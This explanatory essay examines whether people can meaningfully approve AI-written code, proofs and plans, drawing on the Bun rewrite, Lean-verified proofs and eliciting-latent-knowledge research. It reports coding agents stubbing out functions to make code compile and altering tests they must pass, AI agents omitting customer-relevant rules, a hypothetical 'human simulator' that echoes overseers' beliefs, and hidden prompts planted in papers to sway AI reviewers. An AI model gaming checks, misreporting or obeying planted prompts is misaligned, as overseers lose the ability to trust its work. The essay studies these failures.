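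The quality of the code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, whereas it would probably have risen if more bad changes had slipped through. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, human reviews may never have caught much, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, because the reversal rate doesn't measure security holes or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other companies may have smaller gains and fewer unread changes.

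Data from 224 organisations suggest that reviews are becoming less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests that show signs of AI use with those that don't. People reviewed about 80 per cent of those without signs of AI use throughout the period, and the rate for the others was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. But the number of comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request. Many developers leave no trace when they use AI, so some of the code classed as non-AI was probably written with it.

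The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey described both causes of empty approval, lack of time and inability to evaluate the work. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with the code their agents produced, which is a problem of time. Fifty-one per cent found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, which is closer to inability. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Many of them could presumably have understood it with another day's work, so the two causes are hard to separate.

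### A million lines in eleven days

Sometimes even a diligent approver could not evaluate the code. Bun is a popular program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many kinds of memory error. The old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Sumner supervised AI agents that did the whole conversion in 11 days, with about 64 working at once at the peak. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

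The change he approved added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all as the agents worked, he would have had to read about one line a second, day and night, for 11 days. At five seconds a line, which is probably still too fast for difficult code, he would have needed about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. He says he read a lot of the code next to the original and checked that the agents reviewing it were finding real discrepancies, but he relied mostly on tests.

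A test runs part of a program and checks that the result is what it should be. Bun's tests made more than a million such checks, and the new version passed all of them on every type of computer before Sumner merged it. The tests suited this job well because the new program was supposed to behave like the old one, and they already checked the old one's behaviour. The agents therefore did not write the tests used to check their own work. The tests were also in a third language, so nobody had to translate them.

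Sumner confirmed that the tests had run, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. He had reason to check, because earlier in the project he had told the agents to get the code to compile (translate into a program the computer can run), and they had replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. The code would then have compiled but not worked as intended.

Despite the tests, the new version had 19 known bugs that the original did not have. In one case, a line in the original checked a condition and, as part of the check, added a file to a list. The Rust version looked almost the same, but Rust leaves out this type of check when it builds the version meant for users. The file was therefore never added, and a feature that refreshes web pages during development sometimes broke. In another case, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number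 of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects had.

A reader might not have done better. There was about one known regression for every 53,000 lines, so someone who read a random tenth of the code would have seen about two on average. Sumner writes that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A person comparing the two versions side by side could easily approve such a line.

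The team has fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one, so the approval looks like a good decision even though nobody had read all the code. The approval was also more than a formality, because Sumner would presumably have refused to merge a version that failed the tests. However, there may be undiscovered regressions, and the account comes from an interested party. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model he used.

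Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, so he could have judged almost any page of the new code and lacked only the time to judge all of it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a person with no formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent to build a healthcare platform that is now in real use. She couldn't have built it alone, and reading the source code for 35 weeks probably wouldn't have shown her whether it was safe. She could see whether a page of the platform worked, but she would have had trouble judging whether a set of tests covered the right things. Coding agents sometimes change the tests they are supposed to pass, so a full set of passed tests was better evidence for Sumner than it would have been for her.

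### When the tests are wrong

Developers who find an agent's code hard to follow sometimes treat passing tests as evidence that it is correct, according to Dhanorkar and colleagues. But tests can miss faults, as they did with Bun, and they can also reject good code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to compare their models, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the set's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the task never mentioned.

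OpenAI chose problems that looked suspicious, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were all fine, about 16 per cent of the set would have faulty tests. The set has "Verified" in its name because human developers had already screened the problems with some care.

An approver who relies on faulty tests like these will reject some good work. An agent that has to pass them may also change correct code to satisfy them, and the approver will then see a perfect score. Someone therefore has to approve the tests too. Tests are often shorter and easier to read than the program, but their reader has to notice which ones are missing, and a missing test is as easy to overlook as the missing policies in the manager's migration.

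### Losing the ability to check

Bainbridge's irony of automation suggests that the approver's skill, treated so far as fixed, will fade as the approver hands over more work. Bainbridge also argued that watching a machine is exhausting in itself, and that operators who rarely intervene need more training than before.

Mitchell and colleagues write that new programmers who delegate to coding agents from the start may never acquire the knowledge they would need to supervise them. Experienced programmers can also rely on an agent too much when they move slightly outside their field, for example to a programming language they haven't used before. Such a developer may go from not checking the agent's work carefully to being unable to check it, without noticing, because her years of experience still make her feel like an expert.

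*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a 2026 experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which people with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. Salerno and colleagues report that the participants were students, so professionals might have kept more of their advantage.

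The experiment shows that people can finish a task without learning how the result works. This is a problem for approval, because the person who approves the next change to that code knows less about it than if she had written it. But the experiment doesn't show that her general skill has declined. Testing that would require measuring the same developers on unfamiliar code before and after a year or so of working with agents, and comparing them with developers who had worked without agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but that doesn't measure whether a programmer can still find a bug.

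Some developers already seem to be guarding against the loss. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent said they sometimes work without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. This takes time, so a company that judges its engineers by the number of pull requests they merge gives them a reason to stop.

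## Approving scientific and mathematical claims

Long before AI systems wrote papers, mathematicians and scientists had to approve work they could hardly check. A journal editor sends a paper to referees, specialists in the same subject, and usually publishes it only if they are satisfied. Everyone else then relies on their judgment. How well refereeing has worked for the hardest human research gives some indication of how well it can work for AI research.

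### Twelve referees and a pile of cannonballs

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, in which the balls fill about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with three large pieces of computer code. Hales (2024) recounts in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review lasted years, until the twelve referees became exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission.

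The referees were careful and qualified. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias's description of their review. They checked many individual claims, found every one essentially correct, and became strongly convinced that the approach was right. But they couldn't check every step, and the proof was published without their complete certification. Like a reviewer who reads a tenth of a plan, they had good evidence against general carelessness and much weaker evidence against a single fatal mistake. They at least made this limit clear in their verdict, whereas someone who only clicks "approve" doesn't show how much they checked.

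Frustrated by the delay, Hales started a project to have computers check the whole proof. The team finished in 2014, after about 20 years' worth of work and about half a million lines of code. They corrected hundreds of small errors, the most significant of which was in the hardest part of the original text. The referees had been right about the theorem but had let through at least one mistake that needed a published correction.

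### What a proof checker checks

*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines a formal proof as one in which every logical step has been checked, back to the axioms of mathematics. In practice, a program called a proof assistant does the checking. Hales's team used two, HOL Light and Isabelle, and OpenAI's recent proofs use Lean.

A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof in Lean's own language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed list of rules. One rule is that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true. If any step breaks the rules, Lean rejects the proof.

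The kernel is the part that must be correct. HOL Light's kernel has ten rules, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code, and specialists have examined it very closely. The proof can come from anyone, and a dishonest or muddled AI system gains nothing by writing persuasively, because the kernel only checks each step against the rules.

According to Hales and colleagues, three jobs remain for people. The first is to run the check and confirm that it produces the promised theorem. The second is to make sure that nobody added an axiom, since an extra axiom can make almost anything provable. Lean also allows shortcuts, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) lists some of them. For example, an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will accept the gap with a warning. The first two jobs take little time, because Lean can list every axiom and gap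 that a theorem depends on.

The last job is to decide whether the definitions and the final statement mean what people think they mean. Hales and colleagues took pains to keep their statement simple. They gave every ball a radius of 1 and represented it by its centre. A set of centres is a packing if no two different centres are less than 2 apart. The theorem then says that for every packing there is a number c such that a spherical container of any radius r, from 1 upwards, holds at most this many centres:

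πr³/√18 + cr²

The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, and π/√18 is about 0.74, so the first term is Kepler's 74 per cent. The second term allows for the edge of the container, which matters less as the container grows. Someone who remembers their school mathematics could follow this in an afternoon without reading the half a million lines.

Even so, Hales thinks the project's weakest point was a step where people had to compare the meanings of two statements. The team proved one part in Isabelle and translated its statement by hand into HOL Light, where they used it as an assumption. No program checked that the two versions were equivalent.

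### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Suppose an AI system submits a Lean proof of the theorem "for every even number n greater than 2, there are primes p and q such that n = p + q", and Lean accepts the proof.

However, a definition further up the file counts a number as prime if 1 divides it and it divides itself. The author forgot to add that no other number may divide it. Every positive whole number therefore counts as prime, and the proof needs only one line: take p = 1 and q = n − 1. Lean accepts the proof because each step is valid under the definition as written, but the proof shows only that every even number above 2 is the sum of two positive whole numbers. A reader who checks the theorem but skips the definition will think that the AI has proved Goldbach's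 conjecture.

The approver can catch this with little effort by asking for a proof that 4 is prime. If Lean accepts one, the definition is wrong. Hales and colleagues published a similar test, a theorem confirming that their definitions of square root, absolute value and π behave as they should.

Real mistakes can be harder to see. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied faithfully from a textbook can therefore look right but mean something slightly different in Lean. An approver needs to know both the mathematics and Lean's conventions to notice the difference.

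### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys them can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had proved that a blow-up can happen. It published a written proof and a formal proof in Lean.

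According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI said the system needed 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Hales's team took about 20 work years to formalise its proof. The two proofs are very different, but an approver can now reasonably ask for a formal proof in cases where that would once have been absurd.

The proof answers the question the institute asked. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that the official wording from 2000 allows a version in which an outside force, such as gravity, acts on the fluid. OpenAI's system used that version and constructed a very contrived force. Most specialists had been thinking about fluids with no outside force, and within two weeks three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work in that case. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University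 of Chicago, considers the prize problem settled but the main problem still open.

An approver who compared the Lean statement with the official wording would have found that they matched. She would have needed to know the subject well to realize that the wording allowed a less interesting answer. The refrigerator buyer who couldn't state what he wanted had a similar problem, but here some of the world's best mathematicians had agreed on the wording.

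The written proof has a separate problem. OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the two differ. Several steps in the Lean version need stronger assumptions than the same steps in the paper, so they prove less. It is like proving that a bridge can carry lorries under ten tonnes when the paper's claim is that it can carry any lorry. The conclusion can still be right if the rest of the Lean proof uses these steps only where the stronger assumptions hold. But Lean's acceptance gives no assurance about the paper, which relies on the stronger claims.

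Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hales's team was in a similar position, because they rewrote their proof as they formalised it, and they said they could not vouch for the original.

Whether the mismatch matters depends on why somebody wants the proof. A person who only needs to know that a forced fluid can blow up can rely on the Lean version, but a mathematician who wants to borrow a step from the paper cannot, since that step may be false. *Unit* (2026), which presents a new proof checker, proposes aligning formal proofs with detailed written ones so that readers can compare them piece by piece, but acknowledges that even a good match would not establish that the two arguments are the same.

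People can now approve a mathematical result without fully following its proof, as a committee of five outside physicists did in November. OpenAI had announced that a model had solved part of another prize problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The physicists spent about two weeks on the claim and said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked that the Lean formalisation matched the problem, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

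This is a sensible way to divide the work. The physicists were well qualified to judge the meaning of the statement, which they did, and they left about a million lines of steps to the computer. One reason for caution is that OpenAI convened the committee. Another is that defining what it means for a physical theory to exist takes many more definitions than describing how balls can be packed, so there are more places for a mistake like the one about primes. The committee has published the formalisation, so other specialists can repeat the comparison. They can't yet check the written proof, which was still unpublished when the committee announced its verdict.

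### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers had to judge the other main results from the text of the manuscripts.

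The first errors came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a wrong sign in one of the three had invalidated an argument the other two depended on. Accounts differ on who found the mistake, which matters for judging how good OpenAI's own checks are. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

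These seventeen manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection in a day. If two referees each spent a week on every manuscript, the review would take 1,444 working weeks, or about 30 years of one person's time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, at about 40 pages, overwhelming.

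Outside checks have so far been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and Lean had verified only one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results that Lean has not verified.

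Some readers could not get as far as looking for errors. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Mathematicians receive many hopeless proofs from strangers, so deleting badly written ones usually saves time and loses little. But an AI system may present a correct proof badly or a wrong one fluently, so judging proofs by their writing could now lead specialists to reject good work.

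The way OpenAI selected the manuscripts also affects how much trust they deserve. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If, to use invented numbers, the model solved 300 of these problems correctly and produced wrong but convincing proofs for only 2 per cent of the other 3,700, then 74 of its 374 apparent solutions, about a fifth, would be wrong. Lean would reject those 74, but a hurried referee would accept many of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate this risk.

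News reports sometimes wrongly suggested that experts had approved the results. OpenAI consulted a group of mathematicians on how to release the manuscripts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by this group, but IBTimes Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them.

### Research that no program can check

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. A program can confirm that a calculation gives the number in the paper, but not that the experiment was a good test of the hypothesis.

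An ordinary referee has to imagine what a good study of the question would look like. Somebody who had already studied the question could judge the AI's work better, because she would know which experiments were informative and could compare the AI's results with her own. But if she had already done the research, nobody would need the AI to do it.

Some referees use AI to write their reviews. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists a July report that hidden prompts at a conference had exposed AI-written peer reviews. Such a prompt, which people reading the paper don't see, might instruct a chatbot to use a particular odd phrase in the review. A referee who submits the chatbot's answer without much thought will submit the phrase too. Authors can also hide prompts to get favorable reviews, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that prompts aimed at AI reviewers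 have appeared in published papers.

The trap can detect inattention, but a referee who reads every line will pass it even if they can't tell whether the result is sound. Neither report measures how many errors referees miss in AI-written papers, which is what an editor would most like to know. If the model that reviews a paper also helped write it, its favourable review adds as little assurance as a second model's approval of a migration plan.

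### What a non-specialist can approve

The editor of a general science magazine may have to decide whether to report a theorem whose proof she can't follow. She has good grounds to print that the theorem is true if Lean has accepted the proof and specialists independent of the developer confirm that the definitions and the statement express what they are meant to. She doesn't need to understand the proof or trust the AI, and she can ask any experienced Lean user to rerun the check and list the axioms the proof relies on. Hales and colleagues make the same point about their own proof, for which only a small part of the audit needed a specialist in the mathematics.

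Anyone publishing a proof checked in Lean should be careful about what else they print, because Lean's check doesn't cover the accompanying paper unless somebody has compared the two, and it doesn't show that the result is important or new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a well-known list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that he had missed. An email to Bloom would have revealed this, even though a formal check of the proofs would not.

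If a manuscript has no Lean proof, the editor can report that OpenAI claims the result and wait to call it proved until a specialist who has read it confirms the proof. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, which helps someone decide whether the collection deserves attention, but the editor can't tell from this whether a particular manuscript is an exception.

The approver has the least basis for judging experimental claims. A clear prediction whose outcome anyone can see would help, as it does with eclipses, and so would a repeat of the experiment by an independent group. Without either, she could still recommend that somebody fund a repeat, because she would have to judge only whether the answer would be worth the money.

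## Why an honest AI does not restore the check

The manager with the 140-page migration plan could have asked the AI whether the plan would lose any records. If the AI is honest and knows far more about databases than she does, she should learn more from its answer than from reading page 87 herself. So perhaps an approver who can't judge a plan can just ask the AI and rely on its answer.

This is a good argument, and asking the AI can help a lot. Suppose ten of every hundred plans are flawed. When asked directly, the AI recognises eight of the ten and wrongly doubts two of the ninety sound plans. It then endorses 90 plans, of which two are flawed, so the chance of a flaw is about 2 per cent for an endorsed plan, compared with 10 per cent for plans overall. Few human reviewers could do as well, and relying on such an answer is as reasonable as relying on a pharmacist's.

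*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also supports the argument with a mathematical result. It defines a truthful answer as one that is true, and an honest answer as one that is the AI's best guess. It proves that, in suitable conditions, a capable enough AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. If developers built an AI that was both honest and that capable, people could simply believe its answers.

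But if the manager signs whenever the AI says yes, the AI is doing the checking and she is passing on the result. She also gets an answer only to the question she asked.

### The right to refuse

Economists have studied this situation in companies. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive may have the right to reject any project but rarely use it, because the division managers who propose the projects know much more about them.

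In their model, a principal and an agent choose one project from several, or none. Some projects would be so harmful that neither would pick one blindly. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. If the principal finds out, she picks the best project for her and gains B. If only the agent finds out, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α measures how well their interests match, and it is 1 if his favourite is always hers as well. If neither finds out, they do nothing. Learning costs her g(E), which rises with E and is zero if she makes no effort. Her expected payoff is:

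E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

As E approaches zero, this approaches e·α·B. She can still refuse any project, but her benefit depends on how much the agent knows and how well his interests match hers. Aghion and Tirole write that a poorly informed principal "optimally rubber-stamps" the agent's proposal, for fear of choosing something worse.

The table applies this to an approver whose agent is an AI. B is 100, and the values of e and α are invented.

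| AI's chance of being informed (e) | Match of interests (α) | Her payoff if uninformed | Extra payoff if informed, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 72 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 94 | 6 |

Becoming fully informed is worth 70 to her with the weakest AI, but only 6 with the best one. A sensible approver therefore studies the AI's proposals less as it improves. She is better off in the last row than in the first, but nearly all her gain there comes from the AI.

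Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, whose private interests include perks and careers. An obedient AI may have no such interests, but α can still fall below 1 if the AI carries out an instruction that covers only part of what the principal wants. Although the AI never works against her, she then loses as much as she would to a selfish employee.

An honest report of a plan's value does little to restore the check. In the model, the agent may show the principal proof of her payoff from his favourite project. She still accepts it because he chooses which projects to tell her about and she doesn't know of a better one. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

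### The minister's drug budget

Suppose a health minister spends 4 billion a year on medicines. She asks an AI system to cut this by 15 per cent without reducing coverage, meaning that patients stay entitled to every drug they can get now. The AI compares thousands of ways to buy the drugs and recommends one that would save 600 million. Under this plan, the ministry would buy forty common drugs from only one firm in exchange for a large discount.

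The AI reports all of this accurately. The minister asks her officials to check the plan against her instruction, and they confirm that it saves 15 per cent and that every drug stays on the list. She approves it. Two winters later the firm finds contamination in its main factory and closes it for five months, so hospitals run out of several antibiotics.

The AI had also considered a plan with two suppliers, which would have saved 14 per cent. It dropped this plan because the minister had asked for 15. She would have given up the extra 40 million a year in savings for a second supplier, but her instruction didn't mention shortages, and the AI never showed her the alternative.

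The officials' check was worth doing because it would have caught a plan that missed the savings target or removed a drug. But a plan with fragile supply could pass as easily as one with secure supply, so the minister's approval is no evidence about the risk of shortages.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) holds that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation. The minister could have asked for a study of supply risks or rejected the plan. She did neither because comparing the plan with the instruction gave her no reason to.

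Many real ministers would have thought of shortages, which often make the news. The example uses a familiar risk so that readers can see the mistake. An AI that knows more than its approver will often make choices whose risks are much less familiar.

### Four failures without a lie

The minister's mistake was checking a faulty instruction only against itself. Small changes to the story produce three other failures, and the AI is honest in each.

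The AI might be wrong. Suppose the minister does ask whether the firm can supply the whole country, and the AI says yes because the firm's latest accounts include a production line that has since closed. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers weather questions from a station's measurements. If the wind gauge jams and the AI has no way of knowing, it will honestly report that there is no wind.

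Honest answers can also mislead when the AI is uncertain. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if the AI considers it the most probable one, even if it is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Suppose the drug plan depends on ten independent assumptions, and the AI thinks each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the minister asks about them one at a time, an honest AI will answer yes each time. But the chance that all ten are true is only about 35 per cent, so if she asked whether they all hold, the honest answer would be no. She would do better to ask for probabilities.

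In another version, the AI knows about the risk but leaves it out of the summary. It truthfully writes that the savings come from larger contracts, and mentions the single supplier only in an appendix. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh et al., 2026) reports similar omissions by AI customer service agents. One customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the shop's rules allowed her to cancel only her whole order. In one run, the agent explained this, and she decided to keep the order. In another, the agent didn't mention the rule and asked her to confirm that she wanted to cancel the hose, and she confirmed.

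Language models played the customers, and the agents used models from 2024 and 2025. The agent that left out the rule had to write notes, hidden from the customer, before each step. Across five models and three kinds of service, requiring such notes didn't reliably help. With GPT-4.1 in the shop, the chance of completing the same task correctly twice fell from 63 to 52 per cent when notes were required. When agents failed, they had most often left out a rule that limited the customer's choices or a correction of something she wrongly believed. Instructing agents to disclose such information reduced the harm from the notes, so developers may be able to prevent many of these omissions.

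The last version involves a question the approver doesn't know to ask. Suppose the minister remembers shortages and insists on three suppliers. The AI finds three, but all of them buy the active ingredient from the same factory abroad. If she asked where the ingredient came from, the AI would tell her. She doesn't ask, because she assumes that three firms with different names can't all fail at once.

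Economists have a well-known argument that people should be suspicious when someone withholds information. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces it to papers from 1981 about sellers who can't lie but don't have to tell the whole truth. Suppose used cars have inspection scores from 1 to 10. The owner of a car that scored 10 will show buyers the certificate. Buyers then assume that any car without one scored 9 or less, so the owners of the 9s show theirs too, and so on until only the owners of the worst cars don't show a certificate.

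This works only if buyers know that the scores exist. In the *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) model, a buyer who has never heard of the scores learns nothing when the seller doesn't mention one, so sellers of below-average goods can safely keep quiet. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) gives an example in which an informed agent earns more by leaving the principal unaware of a possibility. An honest AI wouldn't do this on purpose, but the minister still can't draw any conclusion from its silence about the ingredient factory.

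These failures need different remedies. Better information would prevent the mistake about the production line, and a fuller summary would mention the single supplier. Neither would necessarily reveal the shared factory, because the AI may know about it without realising that it matters to the minister. And if she judges plans only by whether they meet her instruction, she may still approve the wrong plan after reading a complete and accurate report.

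### Getting the AI to say what it knows

All of this assumes that the AI is honest, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, with an imagined AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence with the best-looking result. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

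The AI must in some sense take the picture into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues want to train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from what it knows. The obvious method is to train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

But two different systems would do equally well in this training. The first, called the direct translator, reports what the AI knows in terms people understand. The second, called the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. In simple cases people are right, so both systems give the same answer. When the thief leaves a convincing picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there. If people make mistakes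 in the training answers, the human simulator gets a better score because it copies the mistakes.

A human simulator would be useless to the minister in the cases where she needs help. If she asked whether the drug supply was secure, it would predict what she would conclude from the report and tell her that. The answer would add nothing to her own opinion, although it would feel like an expert's confirmation.

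Friedl and colleagues prove that this risk remains even if every answer people give in training is correct. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the training set, but would miss subtler faults elsewhere. An AI trained on her labels might learn either to recognise correct code or to predict her verdicts. Both would perform equally well in training, so a training method that doesn't favour one over the other could produce either. If her training labels do contain mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, a fully capable AI will always learn to predict her verdicts.

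The proof shows that a dishonest system is possible, not that it is likely. It also covers only training that depends on the AI's behaviour, so a method that uses what happens inside the model might do better. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead tries telling the model during training how good its evaluator is. When people later use the model, they tell it the evaluator is ideal, hoping it will draw on knowledge the real evaluators lacked.

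### If the problem were solved

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that a fairly modest solution, which they call narrow elicitation, would be enough to use powerful AI safely. The AI would honestly answer questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as whether a person on camera is real. People could ask about basics, such as whether everyone is alive and healthy, and let their wiser future selves answer harder questions about what they want.

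This is a serious challenge to the pessimistic view, because nobody has to understand the AI's plans. The minister could ask, "Will any patient go without a medicine they need in the next five years because of this plan?" She doesn't have to know about ingredient factories to ask this, and an AI that knew about the shared factory would have to take it into account in its answer. Broad questions about results reveal many problems that narrow questions about the plan would miss.

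However, the honest answer for almost any drug plan is that some patients will probably go without medicine. She would have to ask how many, how likely a serious shortage is, and how other plans compare. She would also have to choose which results to ask about. For example, if the plan gradually drives every other drug maker out of the country, patients may be fine for the first five years but badly off in the tenth.

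Christiano and colleagues accept limits like these. The question "How good are the consequences of action A?" is far outside narrow elicitation, and they don't expect narrow elicitation to cover events that people have no way to ask about. In their example, an AI knows that viruses cause flu while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air, and narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to teach them about viruses. The method also wouldn't let people tell random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons they don't understand.

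Their proposal therefore protects people mainly through the AI's honest predictions about whether they will be safe. An approver who asked the right questions and refused approval whenever the answers were bad would make a real difference. But she would rely on the AI for every fact, and on her own list of questions to cover what matters.

### Problems the approver cannot see

An approver usually refuses because of problems she can see. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applies this to the decision to release an AI system. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may well release it with illegible problems unsolved.

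Dai concludes that solving legible problems may do harm. To use invented numbers, suppose leaders will release a system once every problem they can see is solved, which will take six years. Ten illegible problems also remain, and researchers solve one a year, so four will be left at release. If extra researchers help finish the legible problems in three years, seven illegible ones will be left. He thinks it matters more to make illegible problems legible, because leaders would then have a reason to wait.

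Several commenters doubt that leaders would delay releasing a system because of known problems. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems regardless of known problems, solving those problems makes the systems safer without hastening their release. Dai also describes a reply he associates with Christiano, that people may have to solve the legible problems first to learn how to solve the others.

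These objections weaken Dai's advice about what researchers should work on more than they weaken his point about approval. If a careful approver sends a plan back until she can find nothing wrong with it, any problems left when she approves it will be ones she couldn't find. An honest AI may get her to that point sooner. Suppose the minister first objects that the plan drops a cancer drug. The AI can restore the drug within minutes, and she may then approve the single supplier that same afternoon. If the argument had lasted a month, someone might have thought of shortages.

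When asked for examples, Dai wrote a second post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, that lists illegible problems, such as the difficulty of winning a race to build AI while also taking safety precautions. He finds it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about making them all clear to the people who matter. He thinks one possible source of hope is that people might manage to make them clear to future AI advisers.

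### If the AI speaks up

The best reply to the argument so far is probably that a good adviser tells a client what they need to know even if they don't ask. The minister's AI could have said, "You didn't mention shortages, but this plan makes them more likely, and for 40 million a year you could have a second supplier." This would have dealt with the omission, the unasked question and the faulty instruction at once.

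Current systems do this unevenly. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models would offer useful information that users hadn't asked for. In one conversation, a user finishes preparing an exhibition and mentions that she will load her car after work. A good answer suggests loading last the things she will need first. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 37 per cent of the tests in which the user had signalled, as here, that the task was done, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20 per cent. The models did much better early in a conversation, where the best passed 73 per cent.

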